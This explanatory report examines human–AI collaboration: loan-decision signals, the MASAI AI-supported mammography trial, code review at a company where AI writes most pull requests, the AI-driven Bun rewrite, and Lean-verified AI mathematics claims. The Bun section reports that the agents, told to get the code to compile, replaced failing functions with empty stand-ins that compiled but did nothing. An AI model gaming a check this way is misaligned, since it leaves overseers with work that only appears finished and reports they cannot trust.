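Giving people simpler information may help if they combine probabilities badly. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this on 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. Participants read simplified versions of real loan applications, approved those they expected to be repaid on time, and earned $0.10 for each correct decision.

Some participants saw no AI output, and some saw an AI's score as a probability. Others saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that 50% would work best. When both kinds of error are equally bad, someone relying only on the AI would switch from refusing to approving at 50%.

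Suppose an AI estimates that a loan applicant has a 62% chance of repaying. A loan officer with doubts about the application may give that number little weight and refuse. If the officer sees only that the score is above 50%, the applicant looks like anyone else in that group, whose average might be 80%. That is stronger evidence for approval, so the officer is more likely to approve, as the AI's score recommends. An applicant at 95% looks weaker than if the officer saw the exact score, but the officer will probably still approve.

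Participants who saw a yes-or-no signal based on a 50% threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the AI's probability, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the probability. Given a choice, more than half preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the probability.

The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the participants who saw the probability and an ideal decision-maker, leaving about 6 points. In this experiment, an ideal decision-maker would have followed the AI, because the participants' own reading of the applications had no predictive value beyond the AI's score. The simpler signal therefore made human involvement less harmful to the decisions but did not produce synergy.

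The simplified signal could do harm when the loan officer knows something that the AI doesn't. News that an applicant has just lost a job might justify refusing someone with a score of 55% but not someone with a score of 95%, and the loan officer can't tell from the signal which score the applicant has. No single signal will suit everyone. Less experienced participants benefited more from AI, and men improved nearly four times as much as women, although both groups did about equally well without AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing each person's threshold from past decisions would add another 2.5 points.

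### Dividing the cases

Another option is to let the AI decide some cases alone and send the rest to an expert. For example, the AI might assign high confidence to 60 of 100 cases and low confidence to the other 40.

| | 60 confident cases | 40 unsure cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 59 | 26 | 85 |
| Expert alone | 51 | 32 | 83 |
| AI decides the 60, expert the 40 | 59 | 32 | 91 |

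Dividing the cases between the AI and the expert gives a better result here than either would achieve alone. Neither overrules the other, and the expert reads 40 cases instead of 100. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good indicator of which cases the expert handles better.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to assign chest X-rays, given the cost of radiologists' time. Under the best assignment, most patients went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the prediction with their own evidence correctly, it would be best to show them the prediction in many more cases, so this recommendation could change if training corrected their errors.

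Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. A large trial in Sweden provides much better evidence about how to allocate experts' time.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). The second reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. Double reading also nearly doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

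The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI could identify which mammograms needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI.

In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. All the readers could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but readers were supposed to examine the images before turning on the marks. Roughly the top 1% of examinations were flagged as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Difficult cases could go to a meeting of two radiologists.

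The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers that screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers.

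| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

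Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, where only 7.2% of examinations scored high enough to need two readers. Screening in that group found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The 44% figure counts readings rather than hours, so the time saved could be smaller or larger.

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed narrowly. The trial makes a large increase unlikely but does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

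Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the number of interval cancers fell by only about 11. Even at the favourable end of the estimated range, the fall would be about 37. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years otherwise. Finding them may have allowed earlier treatment, but some may have been harmless, and treating those would have done more harm than good.

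The types of cancer found suggest a real benefit. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, reaches the same conclusion. The next screening round should help show whether the benefit is real, since early detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

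### How much the radiologists contributed

MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists and the AI together do better than the AI alone. It shows that most examinations don't need a second radiologist if the first uses this AI. The trial also cannot separate the effect of choosing which examinations get two readers from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks.

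Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists rejected many of the AI's warnings, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that took place. The researchers conclude that radiologists need to keep the final decision so that false alarms stay rare. But an AI working alone could use a stricter threshold, and the trial doesn't show how many cancers it would then miss.

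MASAI's results look much better than those of the chest X-ray experiment, where seeing the AI's predictions brought no average gain. The difference may lie in how the radiologists used the AI. In MASAI, the Swedish radiologists examined each image before turning on the AI's marks, which pointed to particular places they could inspect again. The chest radiologists were given a probability for the whole image, which didn't show them where to look. This explanation is untested, and the two studies also differ in their AI systems, diseases and measures of success. Biopsies could confirm cancers in MASAI, while the chest X-ray study had to rely on expert opinion.

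Another arrangement hides the AI's result from the radiologists until they have finished reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram this way. Examinations that the AI scored highly then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This keeps the AI from influencing the individual readings, but it saves no work unless the AI also replaces one of the readers.

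According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, the same study found that the AI alone and the AI with one radiologist would both have done about as well as two radiologists. Even when the AI read the images alone, radiologists still discussed the examinations it selected and decided whom to recall. The result supports using AI to choose which images people look at, but not removing people altogether.

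### What a written case leaves out

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, distinguishes narrow tasks, such as reading a mammogram, from open-ended reasoning, in which a doctor turns scattered information into a list of possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. It finds that the evidence that AI helps is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where randomised trials have tested it.

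Researchers can test open-ended reasoning by giving doctors and an AI the same written cases. Even if the AI alone scores higher than doctors using it, one argument for keeping doctors involved is that a written case begins after much of their work is done. Somebody has already examined the patient, asked the questions and decided which answers to write down. A doctor seeing a patient may think to ask about a new medicine the patient hasn't mentioned, but in the test, both doctors and the AI have only the written facts.

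In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls (15%) followed symptoms that the women reported, such as a lump. An AI that reads only the mammogram has no access to those reports. CheXpert also lacked the clinical history that improved the chest radiologists' accuracy.

A written case usually ends with a diagnosis, while a doctor can order a test, start a treatment and see the patient again in two days. Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctor is right at the first visit 80% of the time and corrects half of the errors at a follow-up visit, while an AI that makes a single diagnosis is right 88% of the time. The doctor is eventually right in 90% of cases but would score lower than the AI on a test that marked only the first answer. However, an error that takes two days to correct can still do serious harm.

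This reply is a good reason not to treat a test score as a measure of the whole job, but a weaker reason to have doctors review every AI diagnosis. A doctor could examine the patient, enter the findings and then follow the AI's diagnosis, which might work better than overruling it. AI systems can also use more of the information that once only people had. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that some decision-support tools already combine vital signs, laboratory results, clinical history and images. As that becomes common, doctors will have less private information for improving on the AI's answer, unless they gather more from the patient.

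CheXpert and the version of Transpara used in MASAI predate today's general-purpose models, so these studies can't show whether a doctor using a 2026 model does better than that model alone. A fair comparison would randomly assign real patients to one or the other and give the AI the same access to examination findings, further questions and follow-up as the doctor. It would also record the doctors' time, since a small gain in accuracy might take hours that other patients need.

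## Code review when AI writes most of the code

Software projects keep a dated record of every change to their code and of who reviewed it. These records cover years of ordinary work, so they can show what happens when AI speeds up coding but people still have to review the code.

A change usually passes through six steps before it reaches users.

| Step | What happens | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
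| Commit | A programmer saves a set of related changes with a short description | The programmer |
| Pull request | The programmer asks to add one or more commits to the shared code | Automated tests |
| Review | Other people read the change, comment and ask for corrections | Colleagues, and increasingly AI reviewers |
| Merge | Someone adds the approved change to the shared code | Whoever has to approve it |
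| Release | The project packages many merged changes as a numbered version | People who try out early versions |
| Use | People install the new version and run it | Users, who report faults |

An AI agent can now take a task and return a finished pull request. The reviewer then reads code that no colleague wrote, and the person who requested it may not be able to explain it.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

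In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

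AI was probably not the only cause. When the researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a gain of 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so this figure is uncertain too. The gain grew with use and was much larger in code projects started since 2022 than in older ones, where it was not statistically significant.

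The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so it's unlikely that engineers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer code isn't necessarily more useful, though.

The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company responded mainly by handing reviews to AI.

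| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company now handled about 310 pull requests for every 100 it had handled before. These percentages imply that the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many without comment as before. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but reviewers had less time for each one.

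Human review did not get faster. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Among merged pull requests that received a written human comment, the 90th percentile time from first commit to merge rose from 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer changes went through this kind of review. Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster writing unless a team adds checkers or checks less, and this company had done both.

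He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix, rather than a new feature, than they were after merging other code.

These results are only weak evidence that less human review did no harm. A steady merge rate means little if approval has become easier to get. Changes are reverted only after somebody notices a fault, so reverts measure false acceptance late and miss undiscovered faults. Although a smaller share of changes was reverted, the number of reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40% because developers were making so many more changes. The researchers also had no data on service failures or how hard the new code will be to maintain.

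They regard the company's results as an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere, because it put no limit on spending on AI tools, had many new projects, and pushed AI use hard. Monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. A company with a tighter budget and twenty-year-old code would probably gain less.

### Why releases grew much less

Code still has to be released after it is merged. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the effects of AI through to releases, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

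They studied three kinds of tool: programs that complete code as a person types, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
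| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues think human work limits the later stages, because somebody still has to review the changes and launch the product. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

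A simplified version with equal weights shows how strong this limit is. Let *X* be the output of the earlier stage and *H* the human effort at the next one, both starting at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives a final output of

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* doubles and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises to 1.21. If *X* rises tenfold, *Y* reaches 1.26, and further increases in *X* barely raise it. With an elasticity of 1, the tenfold rise would have raised *Y* to 3.2.

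Demirer and colleagues derived the elasticity estimate of 0.25 from the same falling multiples it is supposed to explain, so it isn't independent evidence that people are the bottleneck. If releases had lagged for another reason, the model would still have produced a low elasticity.

Review by colleagues can explain only part of the pattern, because it starts after the author opens a pull request, and by then the multiple has already fallen from 17.3 to 2.5. Programmers may check the AI's code themselves and discard much of it, or the AI may use more lines to do the same thing.

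The fall from 2.5 to 1.3 comes at the stages where colleagues review the code and someone decides what to ship. A shortage of checking is a more plausible cause here, but counting releases can also miss gains. A project that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if each contains twice as many improvements. Coordination also matters, since a team may need to agree on a design, write instructions and prepare customers before a release.

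Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the new software, using data from Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a download site. The number of new apps has broadly increased since mid-2025, although it changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four sites. A growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience.

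A shortage of reviewers can't explain this, because these apps had already been released. They may not have been worth using, or people may not have found them yet, and the researchers can't tell which. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, and the figures for new apps don't include improvements to older ones.

Checking is therefore probably one cause of the gap between pull requests and releases, and a minor cause of the gap between new apps and use. To measure how much it contributes, a company could assign extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams and see whether those teams released more. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises companies to find out where people spend too much of their time and apply AI there. The company that He and colleagues studied did roughly that when it automated review, but the researchers had no release records, so they couldn't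 measure whether the company released more to its customers.

### Experienced developers checking AI's work

Developers have to check their AI-written code before any colleague sees it. In the first half of 2025, this checking could use up the time AI saved.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers on large projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. The developers completed 246 tasks, and when they used AI, it was mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

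The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their own estimates were therefore not a reliable measure of whether AI saved them time.

Screen recordings suggest that some of the time went to reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, which took about 9% of developers' time, and waiting for it, which took another 4%. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. At those rates, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of this effort went into code they never used.

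The developers' expertise may have made AI less useful to them. They already knew the code well, and many of a project's requirements were not written anywhere the AI could read them. Becker and colleagues stress that people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code could have seen large gains. A later study by He and colleagues found smaller gains in older projects, which fits this.

Developers in the trial defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, yet they wrote 47% more code relative to the task's expected length when AI was allowed. Some of the extra lines that Demirer and colleagues counted in AI-assisted projects may therefore be longer ways of doing the same work, though AI may also have led developers to add features or tests.

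These results are now mainly of historical interest. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), the research organisation where Becker and colleagues worked, began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated the change in completion time as follows.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
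| Ten of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point towards a speed-up, but neither rules out a slowdown. The trial had also become hard to run, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, presumably often those where AI helped most. The researchers had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people pickier.

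For example, suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer submits only a third of the tasks where AI helps but all the tasks where it doesn't, the saving measured in the trial will be about 12.5%.

METR therefore thinks that its later estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so it was unclear how many minutes to count for each task. METR judged the results too unreliable to say how large the speed-up had become and began redesigning the study.

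### Porting Bun with an existing test suite

If a project already has good tests, people can spend less time reading its AI-written code. Each test runs part of a program and checks the result against the expected one. Jarred Sumner relied on such tests when he used AI to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used an unreleased Anthropic model for the rewrite. His account is detailed, but he has an interest in the result. He created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

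Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner wanted to switch to Rust because Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes automatically, so every later change would be easier to check.

He first spent about three hours working with Claude on rules for the translation. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and he read over both sets of instructions. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

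Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once on Bun's Rust rewrite. One translated a file, two others looked for errors, and a fourth made corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the code in about two days, but none of it compiled. Getting the program to compile and pass its tests took most of the rest of the 11 days.

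Those tests were written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they did not depend on the language used for Bun itself. On one system, the 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. In the first full run on the project's automated testing system, 972 test files had failures. Two days later, 23 did. Sumner merged the new version after all the tests passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

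The merged change added just over a million lines. At 1,000 lines an hour, a hypothetical and rather fast pace, one person would need about half a year of full-time work to read them all. Sumner instead compared many passages with the original, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, tried the program himself, and made sure the tests were actually running.

Sumner had good reason to supervise the process as well as the results. When he told the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced some functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He changed the instructions so that the AI reviewers would reject suspicious workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

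The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the same work by hand. Nobody tested this estimate, and he says the team would never have attempted the work that way.

Bun was an unusually good candidate for this approach. The new version only had to behave like the old one, so there was little dispute about what counted as correct, and the team had already spent years writing tests. A team building a new product has to decide what the product should do before anyone can write tests for it.

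### What Bun's tests missed

After the merge, the team found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Several came from code that looked almost the same in the two languages but behaved differently.

One necessary step was inside an assertion, a statement that developers use to catch mistakes. Zig ran the assertion in every version of the program, but Rust left it out of the version built for users. As a result, a feature that refreshes a web page while someone edits its code worked for developers but sometimes failed for users.

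Another fault cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The AI had put in a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, with a comment that a later stage should replace it. A careful reviewer could have asked about the comment, but a test would have needed a huge project to reveal the fault.

A third fault crashed the program when it read certain text with an odd number of bytes. Even a large number of tests can miss a fault like this. If a fault affects one input in 100,000, tests that try 1,000 random inputs have only about a 1% chance of finding it. People who write tests do better than chance by choosing awkward cases, but they have to think of each one.

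Bugs in the old version of Bun also indicate how much the tests missed. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs that anyone can reproduce in the last Zig release, which had presumably passed its own tests. In one of them, Bun leaked about 3 megabytes of memory every time it packaged a set of files. Passing the tests showed only that the translation was about as good as a faulty original in the ways the team had thought to test.

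After the merge, the team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software large numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. In 100 billion runs, fuzzing led to about 15 pull requests. Claude writes the fixes and people review them. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't enforce all its usual rules, so this code needs more attention.

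Users began running the translated code before its full release. Sumner says that Claude Code has used it since 17 June 2026 and that hardly anyone noticed. In July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been fully released. This supports Sumner's first claim but doesn't show how many faults remain. The count of 19 also dates from less than two months after the merge, and rare faults may take much longer to appear.

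### When outsiders send the code

Sumner put the agents' output through tests and AI review before it reached him. Maintainers of open-source projects have less control over what reaches them, because anyone can send them a patch or a bug report. They then have to spend time checking what the sender generated.

Few of the security reports sent to the curl project in 2025 were genuine. Given the time spent on each report, that works out to roughly 30 to 40 hours of checking for every real flaw. A sender using a chatbot might have spent a few minutes on each report.

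Reviewers elsewhere have similar complaints. In research cited by He and colleagues, developers called AI-generated contributions "an endless stream of AI slop". Another study they cite found that AI's extra output was adding to the maintenance work of a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

Curl stopped paying for security reports, which removed one reason to send bad ones. Later reports were better, but there were more of them. Better AI tools may have caused both changes, so it is hard to tell what effect the decision had. There might have been even more reports without it.

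Maintainers could also require every report to include a small program that triggers the flaw. A computer could run the program in isolation and reject the report if nothing happened, so a report about functions that don't exist would never reach a person. This would move some of the checking back to the sender. It would also exclude some genuine reports, because some flaws are hard to trigger on demand and not everyone who notices one can write such a program.

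The requirement would have helped curl more in 2025 than in 2026, when more of the work lay in assessing and fixing real flaws.

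## Proofs and research results that machines help to check

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formally written proof follows logically. If an AI system can write both a proof and its formal version, experts may seem to have nothing left to check. AI companies tested this idea on a large scale between August and November 2026, when they published hundreds of claimed solutions to open mathematical problems, some of them with formal proofs.

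### A small proof in Lean

Most of these formal proofs use the proof checker Lean. A user writes a statement in Lean's language and then a proof. This example shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement, which is that if two whole numbers *a* and *b* are each twice some whole number, then *a* + *b* is too. The symbol ∃ means "there exists".

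The last three lines are the proof. They use *k* and *m* for the halves of *a* and *b*, then give *k* + *m* as half of the sum. Lean's built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, `omega`, then proves the required equation, *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*). If the user had given *k* + *m* + 1 instead, this step would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

A small core program, the kernel, checks everything `omega` produces against a fixed set of logical rules. It checks an AI's proof the same way, however the AI arrived at it, so an invalid step can pass only if the kernel has a bug.

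A user can write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean will accept the rest with a warning. People therefore search for this word before they trust a proof. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no `sorry`.

### Proving the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that every even number *n* above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, the claim about *n* could end in either of these ways:

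```
∃ p q, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
∃ p q, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n
```

The first line requires two primes that add up to *n*, which is what Goldbach meant. The second differs by one symbol and requires two numbers that add up to *n* *if* they are both prime. Choosing *p* = 4 satisfies it for every *n*, because 4 isn't prime and so the two numbers don't have to add up to *n*. Lean would accept a very short proof of the second version, and the file might still be named after Goldbach.

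Lean, a proof checker, can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. Somebody who knows the subject has to read the statement and any new definitions it uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used AI to write 18 of the 68 formal statements in a test built on open problems. They passed an initial review, but Epoch warns that errors may remain because its staff are not Lean experts.

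Reading a theorem's statement usually takes far less time than reading its proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had earlier obtained the Jacobian counterexample from Claude, published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's AI. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof has 17 million lines, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read it. Stating the hypothesis takes a few lines, plus a definition of the zeta function.

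Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the files and confirmed the steps. Understanding AI concludes that the proof can be wrong only if all those programs have unnoticed bugs, but the programs don't check whether the file states the real problem. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming that it does by 25 November. Such an error seems unlikely because the statement is so short, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was correct.

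Checking another claim required more knowledge of the subject. The Yang–Mills equations underlie the physics of three of the four fundamental forces. Part of one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems is to establish whether the theory rests on sound mathematics. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved this part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how five outside physicists checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said they were satisfied on 10 November, 15 days after the announcement, but "we do not claim to fully understand" was how they described their grasp of the 1,147-page written proof.

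The physicists could vouch for the result without following the argument, which would have been hard to justify before proof checkers existed. They still had to understand the problem well enough to recognise it when it was written as code.

Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were already in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution.

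### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and another Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof that it can, together with a Lean version. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents working at once reached a solution after 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. The paper claims to prove two of the four statements, any one of which would settle the official problem, and its solution includes a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

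In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof and the written proof don't match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two step by step. At one point the written proof bounds an expression containing the fourth power of an auxiliary function. The Lean proof takes out only the square, bounds the rest differently and doesn't rely on an earlier work that the written proof cites. *Unit* (2026), which presents a new program for checking formal proofs, adds that the Lean version proves some intermediate results in a weaker form.

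This does not refute the claim. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But the Lean code no longer guarantees that the written proof is correct. Mathematicians who want to learn the method will read the paper, and a step that appears only there could still be wrong.

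*Unit* proposes pairing each step of a detailed written proof with a named part of the formal one, to make the two easier to compare. A person who understands both versions still has to compare them. The paper offers no automatic test, and it cites the Cambridge team's argument that no computation can guarantee a faithful translation in general.

By late November, an outside specialist considered OpenAI's Lean proof a genuine solution, but the proof did not support OpenAI's paper step by step. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper making a stronger claim, that a flow can break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that nobody outside their team had checked the paper, and its proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released. The two men had earlier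 accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas for its September proof, which OpenAI denies.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results, which OpenAI selected after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

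Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that, according to the project's files, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts have Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some of the results without Lean proofs could be wrong. According to a company representative cited in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification.

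The first withdrawals came within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of recent reports on faulty papers, describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts with finding the error, while Fakti reports that OpenAI says it found the error in an internal audit.

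Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because experts had read few of the manuscripts closely after one day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the proofs without Lean versions.

Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are hard to read. In Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of them AI garbage and says he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite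 problems and couldn't understand it. Experts may take as long to assess a correct proof they can't follow as they would a wrong one.

Reports up to the end of November mention withdrawals, corrections and first impressions, but give no count of the results that outside mathematicians have confirmed. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the results.

OpenAI has misjudged one of its own proofs before. In February 2026 it published attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident in was wrong.

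### Two weeks to find, a month to check

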